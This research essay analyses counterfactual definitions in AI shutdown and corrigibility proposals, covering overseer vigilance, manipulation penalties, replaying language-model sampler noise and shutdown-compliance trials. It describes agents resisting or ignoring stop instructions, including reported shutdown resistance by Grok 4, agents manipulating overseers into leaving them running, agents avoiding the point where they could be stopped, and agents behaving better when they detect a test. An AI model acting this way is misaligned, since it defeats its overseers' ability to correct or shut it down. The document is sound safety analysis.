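Carey and Everitt's theorem states that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every vigilance-preserving replacement. This holds even if we allow unreliable rules. If the agent ensures vigilance, the present overseer never lapses. A replacement then preserves vigilance exactly when the new overseer never lapses either, a condition that involves only one setting.

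To prove the other direction, Carey and Everitt take an agent that lacks one of the two properties and construct a replacement that exposes the failure. If vigilance is missing, they keep the instructions unchanged and make the utility function harsher. If obedience is missing, they also have the overseer say "stop" in one extra situation. This is never a lapse in vigilance, because a vigilant overseer may stop the agent more often than necessary. These replacements preserve vigilance under every coupling, so the theorem does not depend on anything that data cannot determine.

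### Stopping an agent that should have continued

One condition elsewhere in the same paper really is cross-world. It appears in a result about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent's task is to maximise the user's utility while working out from the user's behaviour what that utility is. Carey and Everitt's Proposition 18 says that such an agent shuts down whenever it should if four conditions hold. Three of them concern the agent: it knows the user's values, it controls its own shutdown, and it knows what the overseer has observed. The other, condition 3, is that the overseer never asks for an unnecessary shutdown:

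P(H=0 | U > U_{D2=0}) = 0

U is the value of what actually happened, and U_{D2=0} is the value of what would have happened if the agent had chosen to shut down. Here we compare the two values within each conversation, whereas vigilance is defined by comparing their averages.

If the agent obeys a stop instruction, the two values are the same and the condition holds automatically, so it matters only when the agent disobeys. Suppose an overseer sees the earlier warning and says "stop", but the agent continues. Continuing is worth 2 or −12, and shutting down would have been worth 4 or −4. If 2 is paired with 4 and −12 with −4, continuing is always worse, so the overseer was right every time and the condition holds. If 2 is paired with −4 and −12 with 4, continuing is better in half of the conversations. The overseer asked for an unnecessary shutdown in that half, so the condition fails. Under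 both pairings, the average is −5 for continuing and 0 for shutting down.

The difficulty disappears if shutdown always has the same payoff. In the chatbot example in Carey (2024), *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, utility is 1 or −1 if the system keeps running and 0 if it shuts down. Condition 3 then requires only that the overseer never stop a conversation that would be worth more than 0 if it continued. Anyone who knew the value of the conversations in which the agent ignored the instruction could check this.

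A fixed payoff is realistic for a chatbot, but less so for systems that do important work. Carey and Everitt mention one in charge of an electricity network, which might be dangerous to switch off directly. The harm from switching it off would presumably depend on the weather, the demand for power and what the system was doing at the time, and some of these would also affect the value of leaving it on.

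### How strongly an agent responds

Carey's thesis acknowledges a similar problem with three concepts for analysing agents' incentives. An agent has a response incentive if the best policy makes its decision depend on something, which is desirable when that thing is an instruction to stop. It has an instrumental control incentive if it can gain by influencing something, such as the overseer. An impact incentive concerns how much the agent's policy changes something compared with a baseline policy, whether or not the agent gains by it.

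The causal graph is often enough to show that such an incentive is absent, as it was for path-specific objectives. But Carey concedes that measuring an incentive's strength would require answering cross-world questions. Measuring it from realistic data would require either independence assumptions or new definitions that are easier to test. His discussion covers the incentive concepts but not the shutdown definitions in the same thesis.

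The unreliable chatbot from the coupling test stops in 60 percent of conversations when told to stop and in 40 percent when told to continue. We might measure its responsiveness by the share of conversations in which changing the instruction would change the outcome. That share is 20 percent if the outcomes are aligned, 52 percent if they are independent and 100 percent if they are opposed. The trial results are therefore consistent with both a chatbot that usually ignores the instruction and one that always reacts to it, though often by doing the opposite.

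### Penalties for manipulation

Designers who worry about manipulation might penalize the agent for changing overseers' decisions. In the trial of persuasive messages, 49 percent of overseers let the agent run after the persuasive message and 21 percent after the neutral one. Suppose sending the persuasive message is worth 0.35 per overseer to the agent, before any penalty.

One possible penalty is the net shift in decisions, 0.49 − 0.21 = 0.28. Another is a charge of 1 for every overseer whom the message turns from stopping the agent to letting it run. The two sound alike, but only the net shift passes the coupling test:

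| | No one turned towards stopping | Decisions independent | No one lets it run after both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turned from stopping to running | 28% | 38.7% | 49% |
| Turned from running to stopping | 0% | 10.7% | 21% |
| Net shift | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Gain from sending, with penalty on net shift | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Gain from sending, with penalty per overseer turned | 0.07 | −0.04 | −0.14 |

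The agent sends the message under every coupling if the penalty is on the net shift. If the penalty is per overseer turned, it sends the message only in the first column. Under that penalty, the agent's choice changes at a threshold of 35 percent of overseers turned, and the trial cannot show whether the true percentage is above or below that.

An agent trained with this penalty would need a coupling, and no observation would correct a wrong one. Carey discusses a theorem suggesting that agents must learn the causal structure of their environment to do well across a wide range of changes to it. But the theorem is about interventions, so it gives no reason to expect that such agents also learn the answers to cross-world questions, which are about situations that can never arise.

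Designers could avoid the uncertainty by assuming that the message never turns anyone from running to stopping. Wang and colleagues show that under an assumption of this kind, called monotonicity, the share of people turned equals the difference between the two rates, here 28 percent. The assumption is common, but it also penalizes the agent least for manipulation. It fails if a sales pitch makes an overseer suspicious enough to switch from running to stopping.

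The net shift can miss changes in individual decisions. Suppose a message made 30 percent of overseers let the agent run instead of stopping it, and made another 30 percent do the reverse. The net shift would be zero, so the agent would receive no penalty for changing 60 percent of the decisions. A designer who objects to that has a counterfactual utility, because the objection depends on what each overseer would otherwise have decided.

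Changing the denominator still leaves a range. Wang and colleagues mention the persuasion rate, which is the share of people who act after a message among those who would not have acted without it. Of every 100 overseers in the trial, 79 would have stopped the agent after a neutral message, and the persuasive message changed the decisions of between 28 and 49 of those 79. The persuasion rate is therefore between 35 and 62 percent.

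Designers of penalties on an agent's general impact face the same choice. They can penalise how far each outcome departs from what would have happened under a baseline policy, which depends on the coupling, or they can penalise the distance between the outcome distributions under the two policies, which does not. Carey notes that quantilisation, a method that keeps an agent's policy close to a trusted one, limits a distance of the second kind.

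### Whether a message was decisive

Investigators may also want to know whether the persuasive message changed a particular overseer's decision. Suppose an overseer received it and let the agent run, and harm followed. The message was decisive if this overseer would have stopped the agent after a neutral message. In that case, we might hesitate to say that the overseer really consented.

Wang and colleagues call the probability of this kind of event the probability of necessity. For an overseer in the trial, it equals (0.49 − *a*)/0.49, where *a* is the fraction of overseers who would let the agent run after either message. The trial shows only that *a* is between 0 and 0.21, so the probability of necessity is between 57 and 100 percent.

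These figures apply when messages are assigned at random. In the earlier example of normal operation, the agent chose which overseers to persuade, and 26 of those 50 let it run. Between 20 and 26 of the 26 would have stopped it after a neutral message, so the probability is between 77 and 100 percent. The lower limit is higher than under random assignment because the agent picked people its messages worked well on.

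Some rules can be applied even though the probability is known only as a range. Suppose a company treats an overseer's permission as invalid if the message was more likely than not to have been decisive. The probability is at least 57 percent, so every permission given after the persuasive message in the trial is invalid. If the rule required a probability of 90 percent, the trial could not show whether the permissions were valid. The same could be true of the first rule if the persuasive message had less effect. For example, if 35 percent of overseers had let the agent run after the neutral message instead of 21 percent, the probability would be between 29 and 100 percent.

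Designers could also wait until each overseer has decided, and then penalize the agent in proportion to the probability that its message was decisive. This has the same problem as the penalty per overseer turned. For every 100 overseers who receive the persuasive message, 49 let the agent run. The penalty for each of those 49 is between 0.57 and 1, so the total is between 28 and 49, the same range as before. Waiting shows what each overseer did after the persuasive message, but the calculation also depends on what that overseer would have done after the neutral one.

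A rule with a clear answer can still be wrong about individuals. If *a* is 0.21, then 21 of the 49 overseers would have let the agent run without the message, and the company would be overriding permission that the message did not cause. If *a* is 0, the rule would be right about all 49. The company has to decide how much it minds overriding people who would have agreed without the message, but it cannot find out how many there are.

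## When the agent is a program that can be rerun

Nobody can find out how many overseers would have agreed without the message, because no overseer can receive both messages in the same case. The agent seems easier to test because it is a program. Its makers can store the conversation up to the overseer's instruction, along with the seed, the number from which the computer generates everything random in the run. To learn whether the agent would have stopped if told to, they can reload both, change the instruction and rerun the program.

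This resembles the exception that Dawid and Senn make for deterministic systems that people fully understand. Nobody fully understands a large neural network, but a rerun doesn't require that, because the computer computes the outcome. Déletang and colleagues likewise applied Dawid's point only to agents that the analyst cannot simulate again. If reruns count, engineers can observe both potential responses, S(1) and S(0), for the same conversation, and could measure the share of conversations in which changing the instruction changes the outcome. A trial of the unreliable chatbot could only place that share between 20 and 100 percent.

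Whether this works depends on what a rerun holds fixed, and so on how a language model makes its random choices.

### How a language model chooses its words

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, describe two steps for each token. First, a neural network uses the prompt and the text so far to assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Then a sampler picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The steps repeat until the sampler picks a special token that ends the text.

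The only apparent randomness comes from the sampler, which gets its numbers from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic procedure whose output looks random. A setting called temperature controls how much the sampler's choices vary. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so the output depends only on the prompt, and rerunning the model with a new prompt answers the counterfactual question. Beckers (2025) says in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that nobody disputes this case. But Chatzi and colleagues cite evidence that models perform worse when forced to be deterministic, so the harder case of temperatures above zero also matters.

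Different samplers can produce exactly the same probabilities. Inverse transform sampling lays the tokens end to end along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability. It then draws one random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token at that point on the line.

The Gumbel-max method draws a separate noise value for every token from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. It adds each value to the logarithm of that token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. With Gumbel noise, the chance of picking each token exactly equals that token's probability.

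Suppose an agent's next token settles whether it carries on or stops. It carries on with probability 0.7 if nobody has told it to stop, and with probability 0.1 if someone has. The table follows two invented draws of the noise through both situations:

| | Carry on | Stop | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **First draw: noise** | 0.5 | 0.8 | |
| Total if not told to stop | 0.14 | −0.40 | Carries on |
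| Total if told to stop | −1.80 | 0.69 | Stops |
| **Second draw: noise** | 3.0 | 0.2 | |
| Total if not told to stop | 2.64 | −1.00 | Carries on |
| Total if told to stop | 0.70 | 0.09 | Carries on |

The agent did the same thing in both runs, but it would have obeyed a stop instruction in the first and ignored one in the second. An engineer who stored the noise can tell the two runs apart.

### Replaying the noise

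Chatzi and colleagues built a working version for two open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. Storing a noise value for every token in a large vocabulary at every step would take a lot of memory, so their program stores the state of the random number generator at each step and regenerates the noise when needed. The original seed alone would not be enough, because an edit that adds or removes tokens would misalign the random numbers with the text.

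In one test, Llama wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island and loses everything she cared about. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model rewrite the rest. With new random noise, the story diverged after a few words. When the model reused the original noise, the story stayed the same for several lines, until Maeve reached the island, wished for her lost love and got him back. The new name had slightly altered the model's probabilities, which eventually changed the ending.

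They also replaced single tokens in answers to 2,000 questions, had the models regenerate the rest of each answer, and compared the results with the original text. For both models, reusing the original noise produced text closer to the original than using new noise did.

The researchers also used the method to look for bias. They had Llama invent census records, changed each person's sex and replayed the rest of the record. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell and most women's stayed the same or rose, although the median incomes of men and women in the original records were equal. The researchers could also have found the average change by rerunning the model with new noise, because it is an interventional quantity. The share of people whose income would have stayed the same is not interventional, because it depends on the sampler.

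If nobody stored the noise, we can sample substitute values with the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024). The method starts from the finished text and draws noise values at random from those that would have produced each of its tokens. These may differ from the original values because many sets of values fit the same text, and each set may lead to a different counterfactual.

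Their experiments changed the model instead of the prompt. One edit to an older model, GPT2-XL, was meant to make it place the Louvre in Rome. The researchers then asked how the original model's sentences would have read if the edited model had written them. The edit moved the Louvre to Rome in only 54.6 percent of the 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris. It also changed other details. In one sentence, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to Pope Hadrian in 1108. Continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences changed by 10 to 15 percent, measured by the changes needed to turn one text into the other, even though this editing technique was the most precise one they tried. Engineers could use the same approach to ask whether a patched agent would have stopped in a conversation where the old one carried on.

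More recent work uses the noise to control similarity. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) want to show students a better version of their own essay that still resembles the original. They reconstruct noise from the student's text, ask a model for a version that would earn a different score, and multiply the noise by an adjustable factor. A larger factor keeps the new version closer to the student's. This is a sensible way to make teaching materials, but it treats the strength of the link between the two texts as a choice, with no correct value to discover.

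### Three answers about one run

The agent in the earlier example carries on with probability 0.7 if nobody tells it to stop and 0.1 if someone does. In one run, nobody told it to stop, and it carried on. Would it have stopped if someone had told it to?

Suppose the sampler uses inverse transform sampling and always lists "carry on" first. Without the instruction, the agent carries on if its random number is below 0.7. With the instruction, it carries on only if the number is below 0.1. The agent carried on without the instruction, so its number was below 0.7. It would have stopped with the instruction if that number was above 0.1, which has probability 6/7. Always listing "stop" first gives the same answer, and so does Gumbel-max. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) shows that with only two options, Gumbel-max keeps the outcome the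 same as often as the probabilities allow.

If the rerun draws new numbers, the first run is irrelevant and the probability is 0.9.

Now suppose the sampler lists the options from most to least likely. Without the instruction, "carry on" comes first and covers 0 to 0.7. With it, "stop" comes first and covers 0 to 0.9. Every number that made the agent carry on without the instruction would make it stop with the instruction, so the probability is 1.

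| Per 100 conversations | Same numbers, same order | New numbers | Same numbers, order reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carries on, but would stop if told | 60 | 63 | 70 |
| Carries on either way | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Stops either way | 30 | 27 | 20 |
| Stops, but would carry on if told to stop | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Total carrying on if not told to stop | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Total carrying on if told to stop | 10 | 10 | 10 |
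| Of those carrying on, share that would have stopped if told | 6/7 | 0.9 | 1 |

The middle column also fits a program that calculates its random numbers from the seed and the prompt together, so that every prompt gets different ones. That program is as deterministic as the other two. Testers could run all three programs a million times under each instruction without finding any difference in how often they stop. The three programs have the same aligned, independent and opposed couplings as before, but now the couplings result from programmers' choices. Lorberbom et al. point out that every sampler implies a coupling. Chatzi et al. and Ravfogel et al. both acknowledge that samplers with identical probabilities can give different counterfactuals.

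Real agents usually write more than one token before they act, and each stored noise value is tied to a position in the text. Suppose the deciding word comes fifth in the original run but ninth in the rerun, because the agent first acknowledges the instruction with four extra words. The two decisions then depend on separate noise values. If the other words are fixed, the probability is 0.9 again, even with a Gumbel-max sampler and perfect records.

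### Is the seed part of the agent?

Dawid's first objection, that no data can settle the answer, fails here. Engineers who control the seed can run both instructions with the same seed and see which column of the table they are in. If we list the seed among the causes of the agent's behaviour, "would it have stopped with this seed if told to?" becomes a question about an ordinary intervention that sets both the seed and the instruction. This leaves open whether we learn anything about the agent from the answer.

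Beckers argues that it does not, because the seed is an implementation detail. Suppose a program uses the date and time as its seed, and someone runs it on a Tuesday. With that seed held fixed, the reply the model would have given to another prompt may differ completely from the one it would have given to that prompt on a Wednesday. But the day of the week is irrelevant to what the user wanted to know. Computer scientists usually interpret programs with random steps similarly, treating the probabilities as basic and ignoring how a machine produces them.

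Beckers also finds the use of Gumbel-max for this purpose ambiguous. An engineer who adopts it replaces the model's sampler but still regards the result as the same model. This assumes that changing the sampler doesn't change the model, yet the counterfactuals depend on which sampler is used.

Under Beckers's alternative, we can see what a model might have written in response to a different prompt by running it on that prompt with new random numbers. This follows from the independence rule Beckers proposed for causal models that include every real cause. For a language model, those causes are the prompt and the preceding tokens, which alone determine each token's probabilities. Changing the prompt therefore changes the causes of every token, so nothing about the original output carries over. If the overseer's instruction arrives halfway through a conversation, everything the agent wrote before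 it stays the same, and only the later tokens need to be sampled again.

This makes counterfactuals easy to estimate even for a commercial model whose workings are secret, but some of the results are odd. Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000 with equal probability, and picks 1. Beckers's rule gives only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would still have picked 1 if the prompt had contained an extra space that left the probabilities unchanged. Gumbel-max replay makes the same pick certain. Or suppose an agent carries on 70 percent of the time whether or not anyone tells it to stop. According to the rule, an agent that carried on would have stopped with probability 0.3 if told to, although the instruction has no influence on it. Comparing the two rates, which are equal, is the right way to test whether the instruction matters, and the 0.3 is not a reliable guide.

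Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel-max as the natural sampler. Renumbering the vocabulary can change the counterfactuals that inverse transform sampling gives, but it doesn't affect Gumbel-max, which attaches its noise to the tokens themselves. They also appeal to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of human choice, in which each option has a fixed score plus independent noise and the highest total wins. If a sampler works this way, uses the same noise distribution for every option and has more than two options, only Gumbel noise gives the right probabilities. But they acknowledge that a sampler need not work this way, and they describe their choice mainly as following precedent.

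Gumbel-max also has a property called counterfactual stability. The output changes to another token only if that token has become more likely relative to the original one. This might seem to ensure that nothing changes without a reason, but it doesn't go quite that far. Suppose the agent can also ask for clarification:

| Probability | Carry on | Stop | Ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not told to stop | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
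| Told to stop | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The instruction doesn't affect how often the agent asks. Yet under a formula that Lorberbom and colleagues derive, an agent that asked would still have asked with probability only 5/7 if told to stop. With probability 2/7, it would have stopped instead. Another sampler could raise that 5/7 to 1 for these two distributions. But Lorberbom and colleagues prove that with three options, no single sampler can keep the output the same as often as possible for every pair of distributions. "As similar as possible to what actually happened" therefore doesn't determine a single sampler either.

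They suggest choosing a sampler for its usefulness in measurement. Engineers who want to estimate the difference between 0.7 and 0.1 can run the agent in pairs, once with the stop instruction and once without. The average difference is 0.6 however they couple the two runs, but the coupling affects how much the results vary. The variance per pair is 0.24 with the same random numbers in the same order, 0.30 with new numbers and 0.44 with the order reversed. Using the same numbers in the same order therefore takes a fifth fewer pairs than using new numbers to reach the same precision. Beckers mentions that the team behind the captain's story used this kind of saving in follow-up work to compare language models. The coupling here is a tool for estimating an interventional quantity, and a different one would only make the work slower.

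Relying on the coupling for a safety judgement can be dangerous. Suppose an auditor replays every conversation in which the agent with the reversing sampler carried on, adding a stop instruction. The agent stops in all of them. The auditor might conclude that it always obeys, although it ignores one stop instruction in ten. It fails only in conversations where it would have stopped without the instruction, and the auditor didn't replay those. If the company then switched to a sampler with a fixed order, the same audit would find failures in one seventh of the replays, even though the agent was no less likely to obey.

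The seed is therefore best understood as a fact about one run. Engineers can use it to reproduce a fault or to find out what this program would have done with the same random numbers. But the next conversation will have a different seed, so the relevant number for deciding whether to trust the agent in a similar situation is 0.9. Engineers can estimate it by loading the stored conversation, giving the stop instruction and running the program many times with new seeds.

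The kind of rerun doesn't matter if the agent always stops when told to, because every kind gives the same answer. If the agent ignores one stop instruction in 1,000, the answer can lie anywhere between 0.9986 and 1, assuming as before that it carries on 70 percent of the time when nobody tells it to stop. The choice of sampler can matter much more for a badly behaved agent. Beckers gives a general example in which the answer can be anything from 0 to 1. This could happen with an agent that carries on 30 percent of the time when nobody tells it to stop and 50 percent of the time when someone does.

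### What a rerun leaves out

Even a rerun of the agent alone needs preparation. Chatzi and colleagues note that current models keep no record of how their samplers behaved, so engineers must decide to store the noise before they know which conversations will matter. Outsiders usually cannot do this, because they have no access to a commercial model's sampler.

Hardware can also prevent an exact replay. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and chips that do many calculations at once may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which slightly alters the probabilities. This matters only when two tokens are almost tied, but one changed token can change the rest of the text. If it happened once in every 10,000 tokens, a run of 5,000 tokens would have a 39 percent chance of at least one change. Beckers claims only that a model at temperature zero is "at least approximately" deterministic.

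The bigger difficulty is that the agent interacts with people and the internet. Engineers can rerun it up to its first reply after the changed instruction. If that reply differs from the original, the user's next message no longer fits, because it answered the original reply. Similarly, if the agent looks up a web page that it never visited in the original run, engineers may have no record of what the page contained then. They can give the agent a sealed copy of its files and programs, but they cannot restore the rest of the internet, or the people on it, to their state at the time.

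So rerunning the agent with a recorded seed can show how it would have responded to a different instruction, but not how the overseer would have responded to a different agent. It doesn't answer Dawid's objection to the general path-specific score, the penalty per overseer turned or the condition on unnecessary shutdowns, because all three depend on how people or the outside world would have responded.

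Designers might replace the overseer with a language model that simulates one, since they could rerun that model as well as the agent. McNichols and colleagues face a similar problem because nobody can record their students' own random processes, so they use a language model in the students' place. But rerunning a simulated overseer shows only what the simulation would have done, not what the real overseer would have done.

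Suppose the simulation matches the 49 and 21 percent from the earlier trial exactly and gives its decision in a single word. Engineers replay each case with the other message to count how many overseers the persuasive one turned from stopping to running. A Gumbel-max sampler gives 28 percent, with none turned the other way. Drawing new random numbers for the replay gives 38.7 percent. A sampler that lists the likeliest option first also gives 28 percent, because stopping is likelier after both messages, but one that reverses the order between the two messages gives 49 percent. These results span the whole range that the trial left open, so the engineers would have measured their own sampler and learned nothing more about how many real overseers the message had turned.

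## Rewriting the proposals as statements about interventions

Dawid thinks decision-makers should replace counterfactual claims with claims about what would follow from each action they could take. Designers could rewrite shutdown proposals this way by drawing the instruction at random, splitting the agent's action in two, or recording the instruction the overseer meant to give. Each rewrite replaces a cross-world quantity with one that experimenters can measure, but the new quantity is not always what the designers originally wanted.

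### Drawing the instruction at random

The general path-specific score of an agent's first action is E[R(real, H(default))], which depends on what this particular overseer would have said after the default action. The first rewrite replaces that instruction with a random draw from the instructions that overseers in general give after the default action:

P(H=1 | do(D1=default)) × E[R | do(D1=real, H=1)] + P(H=0 | do(D1=default)) × E[R | do(D1=real, H=0)]

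Experimenters can estimate this by taking only one first action in each conversation. In some conversations, they take the default action and count how often overseers say "continue". In other conversations, they take the real action, choose the instruction at random with the same probability of "continue", and average the rewards.

This is the mediation formula, but as the definition of a new score it no longer needs the untestable assumption about noise terms.

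The new score ignores any connection between the instruction and the task. Suppose half of all tasks are dangerous, and after the default action overseers stop exactly those tasks. If the agent continues, the real action earns 10 on a safe task and −10 on a dangerous one. A stopped task earns 0. The original score is 5, because overseers stop every dangerous task. When the instruction is drawn at random, safe and dangerous tasks are equally likely to be stopped, so the score is 0.

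Designers can restore some of the connection by drawing separately for each kind of case they can recognise before the agent acts. If a warning light identified the dangerous tasks, separate draws for tasks with and without a warning would bring the score back to 5. If designers left out a relevant fact, the score would be different, but experimenters could still measure that score.

The random draw can also mislead an auditor who wants to know whether manipulation increases reward. Suppose the real action persuades half of all overseers to say "continue" instead of "stop", but their tasks yield no reward either way. The other overseers always say "stop", and their tasks would yield a reward of 1 if continued. Influencing the instruction therefore never raises the reward for any task. But the real action raises the overall rate of "continue" from 0 to 50 percent, and half of all tasks would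 yield 1 if continued. With random draws, the influence therefore appears to add an average reward of 0.25 per task.

In Carey and Everitt's diagram of causal indifference, the instruction already comes from a separate distribution chosen by the designers rather than from the real overseer. Their algorithm gives "continue" and "stop" equal weight. Weighting them instead by how often overseers give each instruction under the default policy could make the agent less safe. For example, the earlier helper that ignores shutdown commands raises the normal reward from 10 to 11 and lowers the shutdown reward from 2 to −50. The agent doesn't build this helper with equal weights, but it does with the default frequencies if overseers stop the default policy less than about 1.9 percent of the time.

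### Splitting the action

Experimenters can sometimes measure the original score. James Robins and Thomas Richardson suggested in 2010 that the parts of a treatment might act along different paths. In their example, smoking might cause heart attacks partly through nicotine's effect on blood pressure and partly through the other substances in smoke. A trial of nicotine-free cigarettes could measure the second effect alone. Statisticians call these separable effects.

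An agent's first action may divide in a similar way, into what the overseer sees and what affects the rest of the world. Suppose an agent changes some software and writes a report for its overseer. By default it works carefully and writes a plain report. The real action combines fast work with a polished report. Half of the tasks are easy and half are hard. After a plain report, overseers let the agent continue on easy tasks and stop it on hard ones. After a polished report, they always let it continue. If the agent continues, careful work earns 0.4, while fast work earns 1 on an easy task and −1 on a hard one. A stopped task earns nothing. The average rewards are:

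| | Careful work | Fast work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain report | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Polished report | 0.4 | 0 |

The path-specific score of the real action is 0.5, because the score combines the fast work with the instruction that follows a plain report. If experimenters could test only the two complete actions, they could not determine this score, even if they could also set the instruction. Their results would fit any score from −0.5 to 0.5, and a random draw would give 0. Experimenters can instead measure the score by sending a plain report with the fast work. Each task then gets one report and one kind of work, so they don't have to assume a coupling.

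This assumes that the overseer responds only to the report and that the report affects the reward only through the instruction. Experimenters can partly check the first assumption by testing whether, after a plain report, overseers say "continue" equally often for careful and fast work. Equal rates don't prove that each overseer would give the same instruction in both situations, but designers who define the score as the result of the experiment don't need that stronger claim.

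*Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) gives a general account of such experiments. In one example, auditors suspect that an automated speeding-ticket system penalises certain car colours. A car's colour might also affect its speed, because other drivers react to it. To separate the two effects, the auditors edit the video to change a blue car to red, so the system receives footage of a red car moving exactly as the blue one did.

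Raghavan and Bareinboim call a distribution realizable if some sequence of physical actions could draw samples from it. Their main constraint is that a case can go through each causal mechanism only once. The software and the overseer are separate mechanisms, so an experimenter can give the software fast work and the overseer a plain report. But the same overseer cannot respond to both a plain report and one with a message in the same case, so the share of overseers who would stop the agent after the first but let it run after the second is not realizable.

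They quote Dawid's remark that nobody can ever observe counterfactuals as an example of a common belief, then show that this belief is too broad. Dawid could reply that the experiment just sets two variables, the report and the work, and that its result is an ordinary interventional quantity. Experimenters can measure the same things under either description.

Some actions cannot be split. In the earlier mood example, the agent's action changed the user's mood, which affected both the instruction and the reward. To measure the path-specific score, an experimenter would need to know the same user's mood after both actions. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) studies agents that learn by splitting actions in experiments, and it therefore requires a list of the inputs that an experimenter can set separately. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification*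 (2026) applies a similar rule to a list of six possible studies of physical activity and diabetes. Five are trials that researchers could run. The paper labels the sixth, which concerns the same person's outcomes with and without the activity, an assumption.

Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, prove that even the combined data from every realizable experiment cannot identify a quantity that is not itself realizable, if researchers assume nothing beyond the causal graph. The theorem also assumes that no outcome has probability zero, so it does not cover cases such as the first chatbot, for which only one coupling was possible.

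Splitting the action weakens oversight. In the experiment, overseers read a plain report written for different work. That may be acceptable in a test, but an agent trained on the resulting score would plan as if its overseer would read the plain report whatever the agent did, so it would have no reason to describe its fast work accurately.

### Recording what the overseer intended

The third rewrite is for questions about whether an agent would have obeyed an instruction it didn't receive. It uses Dawid's distinction between the treatment someone intends to take and the treatment they get. Richardson and Robins welcome this addition to his theory, because without a variable for the intended treatment the theory could not express the effect of treatment on the treated.

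Let H* be the instruction the overseer chooses, and H the signal that reaches the agent. They are normally the same. In an experiment, the system could log H* and then send a randomly chosen H. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general procedure, which is to interrupt a decision-maker just before they act, record their choice as their intention, and then randomise the action.

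For the first chatbot, this would replace the subtraction used earlier. Users chose to let it continue in 75 of every 100 conversations. If the system sent a stop signal in a random sample of those, the chatbot would stop in a third of the sample, so P(S=0 | H*=1, do(H=0)) = 1/3.

The experiment never needs to override an overseer who wants the agent to stop. Turning some "continue" instructions into stop signals is enough to measure obedience, because the logs already show what happens when overseers choose to stop the agent:

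P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = P(H*=0) × P(S=0 | H=0) + P(H*=1) × P(S=0 | H*=1, do(H=0))

For the first chatbot, this gives (0.25 × 1) + (0.75 × 1/3) = 0.5, as before.

The formula assumes that a stop signal has the same effect whether it comes from the overseer or the experimenter, provided it matches what the overseer chose. Richardson and Robins call this distributional consistency. Experimenters could test it by generating some stop signals themselves after overseers had chosen to stop, and comparing the results with the logs. They would find it harder to rule out that the agent recognises a false signal. If a user has just asked for another story and a stop signal arrives, a capable agent might infer that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

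Knowing the overseer's intention can also narrow the range of possible probabilities for a single conversation. The second chatbot stops in 60 percent of conversations when told to stop and in 40 percent when told to continue. Suppose half of all overseers intend to let it continue, and with them it stops 90 percent of the time after a stop signal and 40 percent after a continue signal. With the other half, the figures are 30 and 40 percent, which gives the same overall rates. If an overseer chose to let the chatbot continue and it did, the probability that it would have stopped if told to is between 83 and 100 percent. Without knowing the intentions, the range is 33 to 100 percent. The exact probability is still unknown because the chatbot cannot respond to both signals in the same conversation.

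### What compliance trials measure

Researchers can already measure obedience in language models by giving a model an instruction and counting how often it complies. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues controlled the wording of the prompt in their earlier experiment, so their results show the effect of the instruction to comply, which logs of ordinary use might not show.

Grok 4 resisted in 72 percent of runs with the instruction and in between 88 and 95 percent without it. If it resisted in a run without the instruction, the probability that it would have complied with the instruction is between about 18 and 32 percent, depending on the exact rate and on the coupling. For o3, the same calculation gives at least 97 percent. GPT-5 never resisted when told to comply, so the estimate for it is 100 percent, and the only uncertainty is whether the runs missed a rare failure. More runs would make all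 of these rates more precise, but the coupling would still leave a wide range for Grok 4 alone.

The script automatically decided whether to stop these models, with no overseer involved, so the experiment could not show whether a model would manipulate someone into leaving it on. To test that, researchers would need to include an overseer and record the overseer's choices with and without the model's influence.

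### Leaving the overseer uninformed

A score that gives an agent no reason to influence the instruction also gives it no reason to help the overseer choose well. Suppose a causally indifferent agent would lose 0.1 units of reward under each instruction by reporting its plans clearly to the overseer. Its score would fall from 12 to 11.8 with no offsetting gain, because the agent plans for both instructions whatever the overseer knows.

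Carey and Everitt give an example in which this leads to harm. A user is equally likely to want the agent to stop or to continue. If the agent leaves the user alone, the user gives the right instruction. If the agent manipulates the user, the user sometimes lets it continue when they would have preferred it to stop, and then suffers a loss of 4. Manipulation slightly increases the agent's normal reward. Under both utility indifference and causal indifference, the agent chooses to manipulate, and the user's average utility is −1/4, below the 0 that shutdown would give.

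The agent in this example obeys every instruction it receives, so it would pass an obedience trial. Recording the user's intentions would not reveal the problem either, because the manipulation happens before the user forms them. Experimenters would have to compare users the agent had manipulated with users it had left alone. Carey and Everitt suggest adding safeguards such as training agents to explain the consequences of their plans, or having AI advisers debate a plan's merits in front of the overseer.

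Utility indifference can fail even earlier, if an agent can avoid reaching the point at which someone could stop it. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers an agent with a 10 percent chance of a programming error in its reward. A simple form of compensation gives the agent, on shutdown, the reward it would otherwise expect from that point on. If avoiding that point slightly lowers the agent's expected reward, it doesn't avoid it and accepts shutdown. If avoiding it slightly raises the expected reward, perhaps because the agent can use the shutdown button's hardware for something else, the agent avoids it. The resulting loss of 50 has a probability of only 5 percent, but it outweighs everything the human could gain in the other cases.

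### Betting on the wrong odds

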